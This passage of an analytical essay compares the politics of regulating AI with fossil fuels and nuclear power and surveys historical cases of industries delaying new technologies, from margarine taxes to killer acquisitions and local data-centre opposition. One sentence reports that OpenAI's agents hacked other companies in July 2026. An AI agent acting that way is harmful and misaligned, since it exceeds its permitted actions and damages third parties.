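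| Sunk assets | Mines, oilfields and power plants that already earn money | Unfinished plants that earn nothing | Chips and data centres, some in use and some on order |
| Public opinion in the United States | Divided, largely by party | Turned against new plants by the 1980s | Mostly worried |
| Permission | Companies needed none to emit carbon dioxide | A licence for every plant | None for models, local permits for data centres |

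Having many customers helped fossil fuel companies because drivers notice at once when petrol prices rise. The 1997 advertisements against Kyoto warned of such a rise. Nobody could tell whether a reactor or a coal plant had powered their lights, so few people had a personal reason to defend reactors. AI companies have plenty of users, and many would object if ChatGPT disappeared. But a law to slow AI development would leave today's models running and delay new ones, which users are less likely to defend because they have never tried them.

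A few powerful customers can help an industry resist regulation more than many ordinary ones can. AI companies want electricity from new reactors, and the AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* argues that the US government is using this demand to justify weaker safety rules. SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* describes a proposed exemption that would let some companies build reactors without thick containment structures if they can show on paper that this is safe. The nuclear industry may therefore get weaker rules that it could not win alone.

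Fossil fuel and nuclear companies had different incentives to fight regulation because they had sunk money into different kinds of assets. A carbon limit would have reduced the value of mines and power plants that were already making money. The owner of a half-built reactor had to decide whether to spend billions more on it, and could often save money by giving up. AI developers have both assets that already make money and projects that need further investment. A law that shut down working data centres would meet the same resistance as a carbon limit. Limits on training new models would cost developers less, because they could use the same chips to serve customers with existing models. But chips become outdated within a few years, so their owners can't wait for a better political moment the way an oilfield owner can.

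AI looks most like nuclear power in its potential for sudden accidents. Hinderstein (2026) wrote of Chernobyl that "a nuclear accident anytime is a nuclear accident for all time." Chernobyl damaged the reputation of companies that had never owned a reactor of that type. Casper and colleagues fear that AI could have a "Chernobyl moment" after a long period in which the evidence looked reassuring. Cautious AI developers therefore have a stronger financial interest in stopping careless competitors than oil companies ever had. Other possible harms from AI, such as lost jobs or a gradual loss of human control, would be as hard to trace to one company as the effects of climate change are.

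Public opinion also makes AI more like nuclear power than fossil fuels. Most Americans are worried about AI, and in November 2026 local voters opposed data centres in almost every ballot measure on them. Government support may not help. Lovering's *When Power Becomes a Liability* describes how Taiwan's authoritarian government built reactors in the 1970s and 1980s with little regard for local objections. When the country became a democracy, opposing nuclear power was partly a way of opposing the old government, and the last reactor closed in 2025. If American AI companies rely on President Trump to block state laws, voters could later hold it against them.

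But fossil fuel companies survived decades of public concern, so opinion alone does not explain the two outcomes. Reactors needed a licence and carbon emissions did not, which probably explains more. Emissions were legal until a law or rule restricted them, and the industry's opponents had to win in Congress. Opponents of nuclear power could win before a regulator, a judge or a state government, and the NRC already had the power to tighten the rules after an accident.

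AI models are like fossil fuels in this respect, because no American agency licenses them. After OpenAI's agents hacked other companies in July 2026, the government could not order developers to change their training methods as the NRC had ordered changes to reactors, and the White House settled for a voluntary accord. Data centres are more like reactors, because they need local permits and their neighbours can see them. Opponents of AI who cannot pass a law in Washington may therefore have more success blocking data centres at county planning meetings, although this does little to make models safer. A licensing law would matter so much to investors because AI companies could no longer rely on government inaction, and later governments could make licences harder to obtain without going back to Congress.

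### An industry that announces its own dangers

Casper and colleagues think AI companies and their allies are following a "Deny and Delay Playbook" from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, in which companies call for more evidence whenever regulation is near. They print three unattributed quotations and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from 1965 testimony to Congress about smoking, another from a 1990 paper by the climate sceptic Fred Singer, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047.

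The Global Climate Coalition argued that the science was uncertain, that action would hurt the economy and that other countries had to act too. Opponents of AI regulation similarly argue that the dangers are speculative, that rules will slow innovation and that China will gain. Such arguments can be right even when they serve the interests of the people making them. China, for example, was exempt from cuts under Kyoto and has since become the world's largest emitter of carbon dioxide. The tobacco and oil companies' calls for more evidence were dishonest because their own scientists had already supplied it. Similar wording does not show that AI companies are hiding anything comparable.

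Unlike Exxon's leaders, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all warned publicly about the dangers of their products and called for a slower pace of development. No head of a major oil company told the public in 1982 that its product might cause a catastrophe, and the early nuclear industry mostly promised that reactors were safe. Whatever the motives behind them, the AI leaders' warnings make it much harder to convince the public that the danger is imaginary. Investors who want light regulation have to argue against some of the leaders of companies they have invested in.

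AI companies could still repeat Exxon's conduct on narrower questions. A chief executive may speak freely about the risks of AI in general while the company plays down what its own tests found about the model it is selling. Outsiders could check for this by comparing internal estimates with public statements made at the same time, as Supran and colleagues did for Exxon. Historians waited decades for Exxon's memos, but outside evaluators with access to AI companies' internal records could publish such a comparison within months if the companies let them.

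The climate record also gives little reason to expect that a divided industry will be strictly regulated. BP left the Global Climate Coalition in 1996, most of the large oil and car companies followed over the next few years, and the United States still rejected the Kyoto Protocol. General Electric and PG&E expected to profit from the Waxman-Markey climate bill and outspent its opponents, but the bill failed. AI companies that sincerely want a law could lose in the same way to chipmakers, investors and rivals that only need Congress to do nothing.

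## Have private interests delayed technologies before, and could they delay AI?

Businesses have spent money to keep other people's products off the market, not just to keep their own on sale as fossil fuel companies did. Those who stand to lose from AI could try the same. Individual cases can't show how often this works, because people remember the successful campaigns and forget the rest, so economists have looked for the effect across many technologies at once.

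### Why some new technologies spread slowly

Comin and Hobijn (2009), in *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, studied how 20 technologies spread through 23 countries over two centuries. In an earlier draft (2006), they modeled how the makers of an old technology could pay legislators to burden a new one with regulation. This works only if the old technology is nearly as good as the new one, its makers are few enough to earn profits worth defending, and legislators can take the money without much risk. The telegraph cut the time to send a page from Chicago to New York from ten days to five minutes, so couriers had no chance of stopping it. But in 1893 steamships were only about 20 percent faster than the best sailing ships, so costly regulation of steamships could have kept sail competitive for years.

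Nobody kept records of how much lobbying took place in each country, so Comin and Hobijn had to infer it. Military rule and weak courts might slow the spread of every technology by making a country poorer. But if they slow the telephone, which competed with the telegraph, more than the telegraph, which had no close competitor, lobbying by telegraph interests could explain the difference more easily than poverty could.

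The pattern held for all four political features in the study. Technologies with a close competitor fell further behind under military governments, in less democratic countries, where courts were weak, and where legislatures had more freedom to act. According to the 2006 draft, the effect equals about half of the variation in how far these technologies had spread, after adjusting for the technology and the date.

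The main objection is that the study infers lobbying without observing it, and governments can have their own reasons to protect an old technology. In 1930 the Japanese government, which owned part of the railways, was planning to take control of bus and truck services to protect its own lines. The figure of one half is therefore better understood as the effect of everyone with a stake in the old technology, including the state. That figure also depends on comparing different countries. When Comin and Hobijn looked only at changes within countries, the estimated effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half, and in one version of the test neither was statistically significant.

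China's railways, one of their examples, partly support the argument. In 1899 China had 829 kilometres of railway. Spain, with about a nineteenth of the land, had reached that length 45 years earlier. Owners of Chinese river boats, and officials who profited from shipping rice along the canals, had reason to fear trains. Railway builders could not get permits or had to use Chinese materials, and opponents blew up bridges. Spain had no canal trade to protect, and its railways spread quickly even though its government was about as undemocratic for much of the period. But many Chinese officials also distrusted the foreigners who wanted to build the railways, so the boat owners were probably not the only cause of the delay.

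### Buying a project to shut it down

A company can sometimes stop a competing product without government help. Suppose a drug company earns 100 from a medicine, and a start-up is working on a similar one that would cost 20 to finish and bring in 60. The project is worth 40 to the start-up. But if 50 of that 60 would come from the drug company's own sales, the drug company would lose 10 by buying the project and finishing it, even if it got the project for free. It would pay up to 50 to stop the project, and the start-up should accept anything above 40. Both gain if the drug company buys the project for 45 and shuts it down, but patients never get the new medicine.

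In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Cunningham, Ederer and Ma looked for such deals among more than 16,000 drug projects that over 4,000 companies had started in the previous 25 years. They counted a project as overlapping with the buyer's products if it treated the same kind of illness by the same biological mechanism. After a purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4 percent less likely to continue than acquired projects that didn't overlap. Before the purchase, the two groups had progressed at about the same rate.

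The buyers might have had innocent reasons for closing the projects. The result was the same for start-ups with only one project, which suggests the buyers weren't just keeping the best of several. Only 22 percent of the start-ups' inventors ended up working for the buyer, which suggests the deals weren't mainly a way to hire scientists. It is harder to rule out that a company already selling a similar drug is a better judge of whether the new one will succeed. But that would not explain why the closures were concentrated in markets with little competition and where the buyer's own patent had years left to run, or why so many of the overlapping deals were just small enough to avoid a report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition.

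Cunningham and colleagues estimate that between 5.3 and 7.4 percent of the acquisitions were of this kind, or about 46 to 63 a year. If none of these had harmed development, the industry would have continued about 4 percent more projects. The effect on the industry is modest, but it could matter a great deal to patients with a particular disease. In 2013, for example, Questcor had the only drug of its type for a rare and serious form of infant epilepsy. It bought the American rights to a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, and did not develop it.

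It is also unclear whether banning such deals would leave patients better off. Some investors fund a start-up because they hope a large company will buy it, so a ban could lead to fewer new drug projects. Cunningham and colleagues accept this and call the overall effect on society ambiguous.

### Margarine

American dairy farmers won one of the longest-lasting barriers to a new product. A French chemist invented margarine in the late 1860s as a cheap substitute for butter. Congress put a special tax on it in 1886, and in 1902 raised the tax to 10 cents a pound for margarine coloured to look like butter. Minnesota went further and banned margarine in 1885. When the federal law made that ban invalid, dairy organisations persuaded the legislature to require that all margarine be dyed pink. This ended sales in the state for most of the 1890s, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Minnesota’s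 Margarine Battles, 1885–1975*. The Supreme Court struck down laws of this kind in 1898.

Margarine fraud was a real problem, not one the dairy industry invented to protect itself. Bunk's *You Could Go to Jail for Selling This Now Ubiquitous Food* cites an estimate that dealers passed off more than 60 million pounds of margarine as butter in 1885. Consumers had a legitimate grievance, and dairy farmers had a financial reason to support them, as in Yandle's story of the Baptists and the bootleggers. But a clear label would have dealt with the fraud, so taxing honestly labelled margarine or requiring it to be pink protected only butter sellers.

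The tax lasted 64 years. Margarine became more popular during the Depression and wartime rationing, but according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Tax Reform with a Side of Margarine*, a change in its ingredients broke the coalition behind the tax. Manufacturers had begun using more American crops, including soybeans, so Midwestern congressmen now had constituents on both sides. "Each side is fighting for its own interest," Cecil White of California said during the 1949 House debate. Congress repealed the tax the next year and instead required conspicuous labels. It also made restaurants identify yellow margarine or serve it in triangles, as Time's *Butter Fingers* reported.

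Wisconsin, a dairy state, kept its ban on yellow margarine until 1967, by which time people were smuggling it in "wholesale" from neighbouring states (American Heritage's *Time Machine*). *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* (Dupré, 1999) shows that Canada's rules were stricter and lasted even longer. It is less certain how much the laws held back sales. Americans first ate more margarine than butter in 1957, only seven years after the tax was repealed, but sales had already been growing while it was in force, and some people preferred butter.

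### Magnetic recording and FM radio

The American telephone monopoly AT&T suppressed a technology its own staff had developed. In the 1930s Clarence Hickman, an engineer at its research arm, Bell Labs, built a telephone answering machine that recorded on magnetic tape. AT&T then ordered the lab to stop researching magnetic storage. According to Communications of the ACM, company memos that the historian Mark Clark later found show that AT&T believed Americans would give up the telephone if recording became common.

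AT&T delayed the magnetic answering machine by roughly two decades at most, and only in the United States. The delay is often given as sixty years, but that is how long Hickman's work stayed secret, until Clark came across his laboratory notebook in the 1990s, as Gizmodo describes. Tape reached the United States from Germany after the Second World War, and American customers could buy magnetic answering machines by 1953. AT&T controlled its own laboratory and what customers could connect to its telephone lines, but not the work of German engineers.

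The popular history of FM radio needs a larger correction. In 1933, Edwin Armstrong invented a form of FM that removed most static. In the usual account, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) saw it as a threat to its AM radio business and lobbied the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to move FM to different frequencies in 1945, which made every existing FM set useless. Damn Interesting's *The Tragic Birth of FM Radio* gives roughly this account, and Armstrong's biography, *Man of High Fidelity*, describes FM as "blocked" for nearly a quarter of a century.

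But RCA publicly opposed the move. Time's *More Air for FM*, written during the dispute, lists RCA and its network NBC among the opponents, alongside the FM broadcasters' association. The opponents warned that the change would delay FM and make 500,000 sets obsolete. The FCC wanted the move because it expected sunspots to cause interference on the old frequencies, and the rival network CBS agreed with the FCC. Armstrong and the manufacturer Zenith disputed the engineering, and Broadcasting (1945) shows them still arguing after they had lost. NBC and CBS both had AM networks to protect but took opposite sides, so protecting AM cannot explain both positions.

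The historian Gary Frost also rejects the wider legend, arguing in *Early FM radio* that it leaves out scores of other people who worked on FM over several decades. RCA did fight Armstrong over patents, and the change of frequencies did set FM back. FM grew quickly only in the 1960s, after the FCC allowed stereo broadcasts and stopped many stations from repeating their AM programmes. Still, FM is the most famous example of a company suppressing a better technology, and its delay looks more like the result of a regulator's damaging decision. People who suspect private interests behind every delay in AI could make the same mistake.

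### Valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue

Technologies can also stall without any business profiting from the delay. Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, used this to challenge the belief that nobody can slow AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) lists technologies that she thinks have great economic value but that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons, including human cloning, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the climate) and some medical research. For example, she says that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different governments have adopted similar limits without signing a treaty. China, for instance, imprisoned a Chinese scientist who had edited the genes of human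 babies.

Her reply to the objection that a rival would simply go ahead is a set of small games. Two players each decide whether to build powerful AI, which costs 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, but if anyone builds, there is some chance that both lose 10 in a disaster. Her example uses a 50 percent chance, and the best choice is then to do whatever the other player does. Working through her numbers for other probabilities gives:

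| Chance of disaster if anyone builds | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build, whatever the rival does |
| 45% to 90% | Build if the rival builds, hold back if the rival holds back |
| Above 90% | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. If each player lost 100 in a disaster instead of 10, the lower threshold would fall from 45 percent to about 8 percent. In practice, as in Fudenberg and Koh's similar result, each player's choice depends on how dangerous it believes AI is, so a company that puts the risk at 2 percent will build.

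AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from the group's detailed case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering, and challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. The group thinks companies didn't run them because of strong social norms and because regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful. It also finds that limiting the use of a technology slows its development, because engineers learn to make things cheaper and safer by making more of them.

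These cases offer less hope of slowing AI than they first appear to. A list of technologies that people held back cannot show how often restraint fails, because it leaves out the failures. Most entries in AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* are also suggestions that the group has not investigated. AI Impacts itself raises the most serious doubt, that it is unclear who had an incentive to pursue these technologies. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could charge the world for it. Pfizer would not have earned much more by selling its vaccine a month earlier. AI developers, by contrast, can charge for what they make, and their investors have already put up the money.

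Norms may also work less well against AI. A few respected scientists could discourage geoengineering research while the field was young, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant under construction, but a data centre that trains a new model looks much like one that runs a search engine. And if a single powerful system could cause a catastrophe, stopping most projects would not be enough to prevent one.

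### Who would lose from AI, and what have they won?

Unlike human cloning, AI has organised opponents with money at stake. Comin and Hobijn's model suggests that they should do best where AI is only somewhat better or cheaper than the people it would replace, and where those people already have a union, a licence or a property right to use against it. The results so far fit this reasonably well.

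Writers and actors have used strikes to limit how companies use AI. Hollywood's screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that bars studios from requiring them to use AI or crediting it as an author. Video-game performers went on strike in July 2024 and a year later ratified an agreement that requires their consent before a company makes a digital copy of their voice or body. Both agreements give workers some control over how companies use AI and a share of the proceeds, but they don't ban it, and they bind only the companies that signed.

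Copyright owners went to court. In 2024, Universal Music sued Udio, whose AI generates songs from written requests. They settled in October 2025 and announced a licensed service, and Udio stopped letting users download the songs they made. Comin and Hobijn note in their draft that the makers of a new technology could in principle pay the old one's makers not to obstruct it, but this bargain would be hard to enforce. Copyright makes such a bargain much easier to enforce because a licence is a binding contract. Once a record company earns money from AI music, it has less reason to want AI music to fail, just as soybean farmers gave Midwestern congressmen a reason to stop taxing margarine.

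Licensed professions are in the strongest position to delay a technology, because the law already forbids others to do their work. In August 2025 Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, while allowing licensed therapists to use AI for administrative tasks. The state's association of social workers supported the law. As with margarine, the danger was real, since chatbots had given harmful advice to people in distress. The margarine case also suggests a way to tell whether a rule protects the public or a trade. A rule aimed at the danger would allow a system that proved safe and effective in trials, as labeling rules allowed margarine that was sold honestly. The Illinois law makes no such exception, so the ban could outlast the reason for it. This does not prove that therapists wanted to keep out competitors, because legislators may have doubted that any trial could settle the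 matter.

Residents near data centres may face higher electricity bills, noise and a fall in the value of their homes, and they can use planning rules to oppose construction. A data centre concentrates these harms on one neighbourhood, where people can organise much more easily than consumers across a country. Olson's argument might otherwise lead us to expect residents to stay quiet, because they are numerous and mostly not rich. In the November ballot measures, residents were the most successful of these groups.

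People who fear a catastrophe might see these groups as allies, as the Baptists could have seen the bootleggers. The alliance would be fragile, because a licence fee, a better contract or a lower electricity bill could satisfy the group with money at stake without reducing the danger.

### A use, a data centre and frontier research

Each of these groups can delay something, but what they can delay has different effects on how fast AI advances.

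Blocking a use of AI slows AI research only by reducing the money that developers earn from it. A ban on AI therapy in one state removes a small part of one market. Programming matters most for the speed of research, because developers use AI to help build its successors. Opponents of AI have the least power to block this use, since programmers need no licence, few belong to a union, and AI companies do the work in-house, on their own models.

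Blocking a data centre comes closer to slowing research, because developers need computing power to train models, but blocking one site causes little delay. Suppose a developer's computing power would double every year, and residents permanently stop one of its 20 equal data centres. The developer has 5 percent less computing power than it planned and reaches any given level about four weeks late. If residents everywhere stopped half of its data centres, the delay would be a year. In practice, a company can often build elsewhere. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a huge planned data centre, which would have given it access to city water. The project's developer redesigned it to use less water and carried on just outside the city limits.

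A ruling that developers must license all the text, music and film they train on would affect frontier research more directly, but it might slow the leading companies least. If licences cost $3 billion a year, Anthropic could cover them with about five weeks' revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026, while most start-ups could not pay. Rights holders would then be raising costs for Anthropic's smaller rivals, so a leading developer might decide that the ruling suited it.

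Nobody could stop frontier research the way Questcor stopped Synacthen. Buying Anthropic or OpenAI to close it would take more than a trillion dollars, and the other developers would carry on. A large AI company could more easily buy a small one working on a different and possibly better approach, then abandon the work. Cunningham and colleagues' results suggest that large companies would have less reason to do this while several strong developers compete, because each has less of a monopoly to protect. If one developer came to dominate, it might suppress a promising alternative, as AT&T did with magnetic tape. That could delay a particular kind of AI, including a safer kind, without slowing progress on the dominant company's own models.
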